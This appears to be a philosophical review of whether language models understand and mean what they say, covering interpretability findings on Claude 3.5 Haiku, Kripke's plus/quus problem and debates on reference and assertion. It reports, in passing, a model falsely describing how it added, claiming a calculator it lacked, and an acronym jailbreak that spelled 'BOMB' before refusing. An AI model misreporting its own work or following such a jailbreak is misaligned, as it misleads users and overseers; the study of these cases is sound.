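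3. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. It requires a circuit that works the facts out, so that the model no longer has to store each one.

In 2025, Tarng and colleagues identified a feature for eyes, which illustrates the first level. It is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in the typed face ":)" and for code that draws eyes. These inputs share almost no characters, so a system that only counted which characters tend to follow which would be unlikely to treat them alike.

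The second level depends mostly on the MLPs, the components in which Meng and colleagues edited facts. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with invented numbers. Features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" combine to activate a feature for the bridge. If this feature passes a threshold, the MLP adds to the token's vector 0.9 times the direction for San Francisco, 1.0 times the direction for "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times the direction for "designed by Joseph Strauss". Attention can then carry these facts to later tokens. Beckmann and Queloz's example of a record that changes is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

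Beckmann and Queloz use the same mechanism to explain how a model connects "cat" with "mammal". They count this as conceptual understanding because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a cat, whereas the bridge could have been somewhere else. But a researcher who examined the weights would find one feature raising the activity of another in both cases. The distinction between the first two levels therefore comes from the theory, not the mechanism. A full theory would have to draw that distinction, but Beckmann and Queloz set aside the old dispute over whether anyone can draw it sharply.

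They discuss a circuit that falls short of the third level, the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and now reaches "Michael" again. An early attention component has already marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". A later component looks for a token with that mark and raises the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the circuit carries out a general procedure, but it doesn't connect any facts. Their main example of a circuit that connects facts is the network that learned modular addition by trigonometry, because a single method lets it compute thousands of sums it had never seen.

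Connections inside a system are not obviously the same as the system's grasp of those connections. A railway, for example, connects towns without understanding anything about them. Beckmann and Queloz answer this by taking the network's success on new sums as the sign that it has grasped the principle, so their theory isn't about mechanisms alone. Their standard is also undemanding, since a network can meet it without being able to count.

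### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does an ordinary sum. As Beckmann and Queloz report, several pathways work on 36 + 59 in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the sum, at about 92.
- One determines that the sum ends in 5.
- One determines that it ends in 95.

Each pathway makes some answers more likely, and 95 gets the most support overall.

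The estimate and the last digit would together be enough to find the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest the estimate is always correct if the estimate is out by less than 5. Here the estimate, 92, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The last digit seems to come from something like memory. A review of the research, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. This reminded the reviewer of memorising multiplication tables.

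When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the pathways computed the sum differently.

A theory of the model's competence could describe either the model's internal pathways or the school method of addition. A behavioural specification wouldn't distinguish between them, because both give the same sum. In Quine's terms, the school method fits the model's answers, but only the pathways guide them.

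The two descriptions also suggest different mistakes. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry will answer 85, which is ten too low. She can't make this mistake with 31 + 22, where there is nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit could be ten too high or too low on either sum if its estimate were bad enough. An answer of 43 or 63 to 31 + 22 would suggest that the system used the pathways. This is an inference from the reported pathways, not an experimental result. Such mistakes should also be rare, because of the pathway for the last two digits.

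A theory of how the model adds should describe the pathways it uses. If competence is tacit knowledge, the model may tacitly know something about last digits and rough sizes, provided the same components handle 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and the other sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The model doesn't seem to use the carrying rule, at least when it answers immediately.

The model's explanation is evidence of its ability to explain addition, which is different from its ability to add. A child could learn to add from the explanation, so a theory of the model's ability to explain addition should include the rule for carrying. The explanation is wrong only as a report of what happened inside the model. This error is unsurprising, since the model's training text contained many people's explanations of sums but no description of the model's own circuits.

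The school method could even cause an answer. If the model writes out the steps first, they become part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. Written steps sometimes match internal ones. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, its circuits computed the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and seems to have guessed.

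### Understanding as structure or as ability

Whether the pathways or the answers matter more depends on what one thinks understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish two families of views. On ability-based accounts, a system's understanding consists in what it can do, while on model-based accounts it consists in what the system has inside it, such as a model of the thing it understands.

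They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from a formula:

d = ½gt²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2 seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a measured entry in the table can be more accurate. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent. A scientist, Dr Benchmark, concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Her colleague Dr Decode prefers EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which the table at best implies. They agree on all the facts, but disagree about whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

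Someone with an ability-based account can still agree with Dr Decode. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. But no test covers every possible time, so a tester has to go beyond EQUATION's recorded answers to credit it with a general ability. Chen and colleagues see this as one reason to look inside a system. Model-based accounts have the opposite difficulty, because a system might contain the right structure without that structure affecting its behaviour. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if she often misapplied it, even if research showed that her brain encoded the law.

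The framework also allows extra requirements about a system's history or subjective experience. A requirement about history would help determine what the Golden Gate Bridge feature stands for.

On an ability-based account, Claude understands addition to the extent that it gets sums right, including new ones, and can use them, for example to work out someone's change. The pathways are evidence of how far this ability extends. On a model-based account, whether Claude understands addition depends on whether the pathways have the structure the theorist requires. The pathways reflect two truths about addition: the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum, and their rough sizes determine its rough size. But a theorist who requires a single rule for every digit would conclude that Claude does not understand addition when it answers this way.

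Chen and colleagues also ask people to specify what a system is supposed to understand. Claude's false description of its method suggests that it poorly understands how it adds, but it could still understand addition well on either kind of account.

### Correct answers without the right structure

Like the imaginary person who misapplies Newton's law, some language models define a concept correctly and then misapply it (Mancoridis et al., 2025). Someone who understands a word can do more than define it. By Dummett's standard, a speaker who understands "square" must be able to recognise squares and draw conclusions about them. A person who gives a good definition can usually do these other things too, but in a model a tester has to check them separately.

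A system can also predict well with a bad internal model. Chen and colleagues mention one that learned from taxi routes and predicted them well, but sequences of its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. A passenger who wanted ordinary directions might never have noticed. An ability-based account could still expose the fault with a wider test, such as closing a road and asking for another route. The evidence for the bad map was itself behavioural, since researchers reconstructed the map from the system's predictions.

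Vafa and colleagues (2025) reported a related case in which a model predicts orbits without recovering the force law. Such a model may still understand orbits to some degree. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, compares three astronomers. Tycho Brahe could list where Mars had been and estimate its position between observations. Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler didn't have the force law, yet he understood more than Brahe. To judge how much the model understands, we would need to know whether its predictions come from one pattern that covers all orbits, like Kepler's, or from many local estimates.

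A model's output sometimes suggests a thought that the model hadn't formed. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to answer, although it refuses the same request when asked directly. Separate operations had each favoured one letter, and nothing had combined the letters into a word before the model wrote it. The model didn't immediately connect the word with the request to make one, and refused only in its next sentence, after it had written about making a bomb. A reader who saw only the word "BOMB" would naturally assume that the model already knew what the user wanted.

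All these mechanisms formed during training. Beckmann and Queloz call a grasp of principles acquired this way crystallised understanding, and ask whether models also have fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while working on a problem. The main test is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of pictures and has to find the rule that turns the first picture in each pair into the second. The rule might be that blue pixels fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz reported that this was typically harder for models at the time than for people.

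On an ability-based account, a higher score on these puzzles would count directly towards understanding, whereas on a model-based account someone would still have to find out how the system achieved it. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from a model together with its tools, so they would also ask which of the two the score describes.

### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn proposes that deep learning systems have real understanding, but of a fractured kind. On his account, a system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four conditions:

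1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of that thing.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to the thing itself.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn explains memorisation by comparing the lengths of descriptions. A hypothesis H captures a pattern in the data D only if using it makes the whole description shorter:

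L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of what we must add to the hypothesis to recover the data, and L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data. For example, a list of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. A system that stores all of them has a description no shorter than the plain list, while a system that combines a 100-entry table of last digits with a short method for estimating size has found a much shorter one. A system that has found the pattern should also give the same answer when irrelevant details change, such as when someone writes "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" instead of "36 + 59".

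Freeborn calls such understanding fractured because it falls short of an ideal of scientific understanding. The variables inside a network often don't match the natural variables of the subject. The network doesn't explicitly derive the regularities it has learned from anything more basic, and it tends to use many local rules instead of a few general ones. Freeborn's proposal is close to what Kumar's group suspected after comparing the two skull networks.

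Freeborn doesn't apply the proposal to language models. He thinks they raise two separate questions: whether they understand human language, and whether that also lets them understand the world. But addition is a well-defined subject, like those in his examples, and Claude's pathways seem to fit the proposal well. The school method doesn't use an estimate like Claude's "about 92". The pathways don't derive the sum from counting, and they treat its size and its last digit separately, although one rule could cover both. By Freeborn's standard, Claude would understand addition to some degree, but its understanding would be fragmented.

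Freeborn's fourth condition requires the system itself, not an outside observer, to derive the property. His first example makes this hard to apply. He trained a small network to return a number for any point in space, with zero marking the surface of a ring, and he concludes that the system has a structural understanding of the fact that the ring has exactly one hole. However, the network only returns numbers, and a separate program finds the surface and counts its holes. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system, although in a footnote he describes the step that finds the surface as the investigator's tool. The boundary between system and observer matters even more with a language model. A probe that researchers train afterwards can show that the model contains some information, but by Freeborn's rule it doesn't show that the model can use it.

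### The comparison with people

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a motley mix of mechanisms. They compare its output to the verdict of a gigantic committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work they discuss, found a way to separate some of these mechanisms. They measured how much small changes to different weights worsened a model's predictions, averaged over many inputs. Changing weights that many inputs rely on has a large effect on this average, while changing weights that serve a few special cases barely affects it.

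When Merullo's group removed the weights that barely mattered on average, the model became much worse at reciting its training text and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This is good evidence that general procedures and memorised material are partly separate. However, a general principle that the model rarely needed would look like memorised material on this measure. Even a complete list of the model's components wouldn't explain how they work together to produce an answer. Kelly makes a similar point in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, comparing a catalogue of circuits to a parts list, which doesn't explain how an engine works.

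Like models, people may combine several methods and then describe a different one when asked. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head might add 60 and take away 1, while using a rough sense of the total to rule out 85. If a child then asks her how she did it, she might describe carrying, because that is how she learned to explain sums. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Freeborn suspects that most human understanding is tacit, like that of a physicist who catches a ball without calculating its path. McDowell denied that understanding a speaker means forming hypotheses about hidden mechanisms.

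Using mixed mechanisms, or reporting them falsely, is not enough to show a lack of understanding, because by that standard hardly anyone would understand addition.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts, but argue that people can also override them and look for simpler principles that unify what they know. Someone who doubts her quick answer can work through the method she described and correct the answer if the results differ. Her explanation may guide this second attempt even if it misdescribes the first. An experimenter could test whether a model's explanation plays the same role by interfering with the model's estimate so that its quick answer is wrong, then asking it to check the sum. Beckmann and Queloz offer much less evidence about people than about models, so the difference between the two may be one of degree.

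Claude 3.5 Haiku has a simple self-monitoring mechanism. Features for declining to answer are active by default in its conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore names the sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when the question is about an unknown Michael Batkin. The mechanism can fail. When someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. His familiar name seems to have been enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model didn't have the answer.

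Mixed mechanisms matter most for what a tester can infer from a good performance. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam that qualifies American lawyers. Such a score is good evidence that a law graduate can also handle cases unlike those in the exam, because examiners know roughly how people come to do well. But GPT-4 may have reached some answers from memory, some by a shortcut and others by a general rule. A tester would have to give it new kinds of cases or examine its internal mechanisms to find out which.

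## Whether mechanisms leave out rules, truth and assertion

A complete account of how Claude adds would explain both its right and wrong answers, because both have causes in the model's circuits. But it might not explain why the wrong answers are wrong. If Claude answered 105 to 36 + 59, this would be a mistake only if "plus" means addition when Claude uses it, and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a speaker could give the word that meaning. Some have similar doubts about truth, assertion and reference.

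### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have answered 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Since 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, all her earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition by "plus".

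She might say that she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. He can reinterpret any further rule she offers in the same way.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) extends the argument to every linguistic expression, and concludes that a model based only on a finite number of past uses can't capture what expressions mean. But by that reasoning people couldn't capture what expressions mean either, since they also learn words from a finite number of uses. Finite training can also leave a system with a definite way of handling new cases. The adding network that Nanda and his colleagues studied, for example, could do nearly all the sums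 it had not seen. The sceptic can accept this and still ask what makes one way of handling new cases correct.

Kripke argued that the woman's dispositions can't settle whether she meant addition, even if she was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she always forgets to carry, her dispositions fit a function on which 36 + 59 is 85, and a theorist who relied on them would have to say that 85 was the right answer for what she meant. Dispositions also determine only what she will say, not what she ought to say given what she means by "plus".

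These objections apply equally to dispositions inside a head or a machine. Kripke pointed out that a real machine has finitely many parts, which can melt or slip. Whether this counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine's designer wanted it to do, not on its physical state alone. Similarly, researchers who knew all of Claude's weights could define a function, "claddition", whose value for any two numbers is whatever Claude answers when asked to add them. Claude's circuits would compute claddition perfectly, even when Claude wrongly answered 105 to 36 + 59.

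A dispositionalist can reply that an ability to add consists of simpler abilities. To add 68 and 57 by the school method, the woman only needs to add single digits and carry. These few dispositions determine an answer for numbers of any length, even those she would never have time to finish adding, and none of them changes at 57. If the sceptic asks what she means by "carry", she can say that she simply carries and doesn't have to interpret the word.

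Knowledge of mechanisms can also help the dispositionalist explain some mistakes as interference. In the model that Kim and colleagues studied, factual knowledge could override the machinery for syllogisms. If the model accepted a valid argument after experimenters blocked the override, that would be a reason to call its earlier rejection a mistake. But interference doesn't explain every error. A Pizza network with only one circle fails on nearly opposite numbers because of its algorithm. If meaning depends on dispositions alone, this network is correctly computing something other than addition.

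Kripke accepted that no fact about the woman in isolation makes it true that she means addition. His solution appeals to her community, whose members say that she means addition if her answers usually agree with theirs, and correct her when she goes wrong. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also looks for an answer in the norms that arise from the social function of language. On this view, 105 is wrong because of how English speakers use "plus", and nobody could discover that by examining Claude's weights.

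The communal solution faces the same doubt, because a community has also worked out only finitely many sums. The sceptic can ask whether everyone has meant quus, with a limit larger than any number yet added. It is also hard to define who belongs to the community. People correct a faulty calculator by repairing it, but we don't usually say that the calculator follows a rule. The best response seems to combine the two replies. A community's use of "plus" settles which answers are correct, and a mechanism explains whether a system reaches them by a general method.

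### What truth is for

The toy theory of Paris and Tokyo gives the conditions under which each of its four sentences is true, but not why anyone should care whether a sentence is true. In *Truth* (1959), Dummett compared a theory with this kind of omission to a description of chess that lists the final positions in which each side wins but leaves out that players try to win. Someone who learned only the list could sort the positions correctly without knowing what to do in a game. Similarly, someone who could sort sentences into true and false would still need to know that speakers aim to assert the true ones.

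Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses this comparison to raise a doubt about whether language models know what sentences mean. He starts with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity, in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Such speakers have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what a hearer wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

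1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To make assertions, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present models can't make assertions.
7. Anyone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to use truth to govern assertions.
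8. Present models don't know how to do this, because it requires discursive respect. So they don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true.

Almotahari then asks how a model could know what a sentence means without understanding what it is for the sentence to be true. He presents this as a challenge rather than a proof that models don't know English.

The fourth and fifth premises concern how knowledge passes from one person to another. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that passengers may learn it in different ways. They can trust the employee because she is trying to get things right for them, whereas they may rely on the computer as they would on an accurate clock.

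People can know how to do things they are unable to do, which complicates the eighth step. A violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play a sonata. Almotahari replies that the violinist could play again if the injury were gone, whereas a model would need to gain something it has never had.

### Whether we would owe a model respect

The second premise is the most doubtful. Almotahari defends it by considering how we may treat models. We owe a friend an explanation or an apology if we walk off while they are speaking, but we owe a chatbot nothing if we close the browser tab while it is answering. When two people cooperate and one respects the other's goals, fairness requires the other to return that respect. So if models had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them, and since we don't owe it to them, they must lack it.

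Almotahari suggests that we owe models no such respect because disrespect can't harm them as it harms people, for example by making them feel small. This weakens his argument. If that is why we owe a model nothing, we would still owe it nothing however carefully it took our goals into account, so the lack of an obligation would not be evidence about whether it does.

A librarian whom no rudeness could hurt might still find out what each reader needs and take care to give accurate answers. It would be strange to conclude from her invulnerability that she isn't cooperative, let alone that she doesn't know what truth is. Almotahari could reply that readers can wrong her without hurting her, and he offers vulnerability only as one possible basis for the obligation. But he would then need to say what the basis is and why models lack it.

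He also considers whether a model might have "quasi-respect", which would play the same role in conversation as respect without the same moral importance. He rejects this because he thinks the power to impose an obligation is essential to that role. Dummett's comparison with chess counts against him. A chess program uses the difference between winning and losing to choose its moves, even though nobody owes it good sportsmanship. If using truth to choose what to say is different, it must be because of something about conversation that the comparison leaves out.

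Models' tendency to state falsehoods fluently gives Almotahari more direct evidence for the second premise. Their basic training rewards plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. But this is a fact about mechanisms and training, which developers can change. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline questions about unfamiliar people, and these crudely make what it says depend on what it knows. A researcher could test how far a model's statements depend on the truth by comparing them with its internal records, especially when a user would prefer to hear something false.

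If the doubt is only about this kind of control, knowing more about the mechanism could resolve it. But Almotahari's main argument requires moral standing, which no circuit diagram includes, though inspecting the mechanism might provide evidence about whether anything could harm the model.

### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Almotahari in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker's words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if she has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. If they are right, "Paris is in France" means nothing when a model produces it.

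Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with a speaker called Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about that. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though the situation strongly suggests another meaning.

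Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this is true of all words, not only ambiguous ones, because every word could have had other meanings and a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The speaker needn't think about conventions or be able to describe them. Drawing on Evans and Davies, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that she can have implicit beliefs about meaning if she has a system of concepts that correspond to her words, and implicit intentions if her thoughts explain what she says.

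This makes their second premise partly a claim about mechanisms. They argue that cutting text into tokens loses information about meaning, and that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whichever meaning the writer intended. The model is trained only on which tokens follow others. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they represent words.

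The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's initial vector for the word. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that attention then changes this vector to suit the context, so "bank" can end up with one vector in a text about rivers and another in a text about money. An experimenter could copy the later activity for "bat" from a sentence about caves into a sentence about cricket, and see whether the model went on to write about wings. If it did, the model would have separate states for the two meanings, and these would help explain what it writes.

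Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that a model chooses its words partly at random and can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sita may word directions to a university in various ways, but each version expresses what she believes about the route. A tester can check how far a model resembles Sita by asking it for the same route a hundred times. If the wording varied but the answers always named the same stations, that would be some evidence of a common state behind them.

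No such experiment would fully satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because they also argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But one could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain. To show that her concept is about flying animals, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need something besides its internal structure, such as its connection with animals she has seen or heard about. Their argument then depends on the concept's history, and a defender of language models can ask whether a model's history might be enough. Millière and Buckner also warn against sweeping claims about what neural networks can't do in principle, when no experiment could count against those claims.

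### Using a public language

Grindrod thinks that much of this debate starts with the wrong kind of theory. Some theories explain why thoughts and other mental states have meaning, and others explain why words do. Since models produce words, he proposes using the second kind, and argues that models' outputs are meaningful under two existing theories of that kind.

Evans thought that a community associates a body of information with each name, and he distinguished the people who produce this information from those who only consume it. Aristotle's contemporaries could meet him and add to what people knew about him. People today can only learn about him from others, but they still refer to him when they use his name. Grindrod argues that language models are also consumers. They store a great deal of the information associated with names and can use it flexibly, although they never meet the people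 or visit the places.

The other is Ruth Millikan's account, on which people keep using a word partly because it has served a purpose for speakers and hearers. This history gives the word its meaning, whatever the person using it is thinking. If an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like a sentence, the trail means nothing, because the resemblance is a coincidence. When a model writes "Paris" where people would, the match is not a coincidence, because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people used the word, and those circumstances depended on what the word did for them.

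Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a similar proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen. In one of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She can then say something false about Peano, though she knew nothing about him before. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that she can do this, but they think she succeeds only because she implicitly intends to use the name as the website did. Kripke had similarly pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor.

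The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the connection between a name and its earlier use, but not that a speaker needs an extra intention to preserve that connection. Grindrod cites the philosopher Emma Borg's suggestion that intentions may be necessary to establish a convention but not each time someone follows it.

Grindrod admits that ambiguity is harder for him to explain. Evans kept a role for speakers' intentions, mainly to settle which of several meanings a word has. Grindrod sets this part of Evans's account aside and mentions other possibilities, such as later conversation determining what a word referred to. He also suggests that words such as "that" may have more than one meaning on a single occasion, and that intentions may be one source of meaning among several.

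Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that nothing determines what "bat" means in this answer, and that readers choose the animal because it makes the answer useful. They call this ersatz meaning, which readers attribute by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. But if the model has separate states for the two senses of "bat", a question about mammals probably activated the one for the animal. Other cases may have no answer. If a model writes, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," perhaps nothing determines who was wearing them. The second sentence would then be indeterminate between a few meanings rather than meaningless.

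Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the machine preserves what the author wrote. They deny that language models preserve meaning, because a model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs if people had written the same texts but English words had meant something different. But a photocopier would also have made the same marks if the author's words had meant something different, so this can't explain why photocopies have meaning and model outputs don't. A better reason to distinguish them is that models write new sentences, so anyone who thinks their outputs have meaning has to explain how old words keep their meanings in new combinations. The toy theory suggests an explanation through its axioms for words and its rule for combining them.

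Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, rejects the demand for intentions more generally. On Grice's analysis, a speaker who means something intends her audience to recognise her intention. Leighton objects that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" has no intention this complicated, and that the words "I now pronounce you" depend more on an official's role than on private thoughts. He concludes that models can take part in language by responding to its norms, even if they can't take responsibility for what they say. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the idea that a chain of earlier human uses connects a model's names to things, but holds that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true.

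Grindrod has the stronger case in this dispute if the question is only what the words mean. His defence relies on the history of a public language, and on enough about the model's mechanism to show that the model uses this history. But he sets aside intelligence and consciousness, so someone can accept his whole argument and still doubt that a language model understands anything.

### A history that connects states to things

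The meaning of a model's words might come entirely from the public. A stronger claim is that the model's internal states are themselves about things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this is possible even for a model that has only ever received text. They think that a state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
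2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system to succeed.

Text can satisfy the first condition because people write about what they have seen, measured and heard from others. A model is connected to Canberra through these people, as is a reader who has never been to Australia. The second condition is harder to meet. If a model is rewarded only for predicting text, training may preserve its states because they carry information about words, and such states need not be about Canberra.

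Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest answer comes from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Suppose some training texts wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia. Training a model only to predict text would push it to give "Sydney" some probability in similar contexts. If developers then reward true answers, internal states that lead to "Canberra" are more likely to survive, and they survive because Canberra is the capital. This training history also sets a standard by which the states can misrepresent the world.

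In practice, developers often reward answers that human raters believe to be true. If most raters thought that Sydney was the capital, training would favour "Sydney". The raters' opinions usually depend on facts about the world, so their errors make the training less reliable but don't show that the model's states are only about those opinions, as a critic could claim. Schoolchildren also learn geography from teachers who reward the answers they believe, and we don't conclude that the children are thinking only about their teachers.

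Grindrod objects that it would be odd if whether a model has meaning depended on later training, because models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that later training has become more central to what models can do, so his objection is weaker for recent models. They also suggest, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough for meaning, and Othello-GPT's record of the board seems to be an example.

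Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels unless training has selected its states for carrying information about the objects shown. Its states might also be about features of the world that people have no words for. To find out what they are about, a researcher would need the history of the model's training as well as a description of its circuits. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that having such states is enough for understanding, and they say it doesn't entail having a mind.

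### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts views about meaning in language models into five positions and adds a sixth of his own. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (e.g. knowing that a car is a vehicle), from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and things (e.g. connecting "car" with actual cars).

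| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Internal structure that resembles the structure of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Chains of communication that lead back to things |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | Training with human feedback |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Internal structure and external causes |

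Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the first position, but suspects that its supporters would accept the second if pressed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to be an exception. They deny that even "and" has a meaning in a model's output, although the model may use it according to the rules of logic. An electrical switch that turns on a light only when two inputs are on follows the same pattern, but it doesn't mean "and". In their view, the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the model's other words express something true or false.

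Grindrod is closest to the fourth position, because he relies on a public language with a history. Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth, though their suggestion about board games doesn't quite fit there. Almotahari doesn't fit anywhere in the table. He allows that a model may know a great deal about the world but doubts whether it understands truth.

To support the third position, Søgaard points out that researchers can match the vectors for words in two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without giving the system any translations. This would be hard to explain if the vectors reflected only the grammar of each language. But the method matches one representation with another, and Søgaard accepts that this gives reference only in a weak sense. Further knowledge of a model's internal structure could strengthen the evidence for such matches but couldn't by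 itself connect either representation to the world.

Søgaard's main objection to the fifth position is a thought experiment. Suppose a model already works so well in conversation that training it with human feedback doesn't change any of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, but according to the fifth position, only the chatbot's words refer to things. If people copied both models and then copied the copies, some of the files would have referential semantics and others wouldn't, though nobody could tell which by examining them. Søgaard thinks this is absurd.

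The result is less absurd for reference than for understanding. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from real money only in its history, and two identical states could likewise be about different things because their histories differ. But it is hard to believe that only one of two identical models understands a conversation when both would respond to everything in the same way. A learning history is therefore more promising as an explanation of what a model's states are about than of its competence.

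Søgaard also thinks the fourth position is too permissive if it treats a connection to human communication as enough for understanding. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have that connection. He also imagines two networks with the same training data, which includes only one sentence about slamming doors, "Benny slams the door." Both predict "door" at the end, but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny", so the first seems to understand a little more. To find the difference, someone would have to test them on a sentence about another person slamming something, or look at what causes their predictions.

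Søgaard's own position combines internal structure with external causes, and he suggests that words may differ in how much they depend on each. A colour word might refer to a colour because the model arranges colours much as people do. "Paris" has to depend more on the word's history, since a city with the same features in another country would fit the same place in the model's internal structure.
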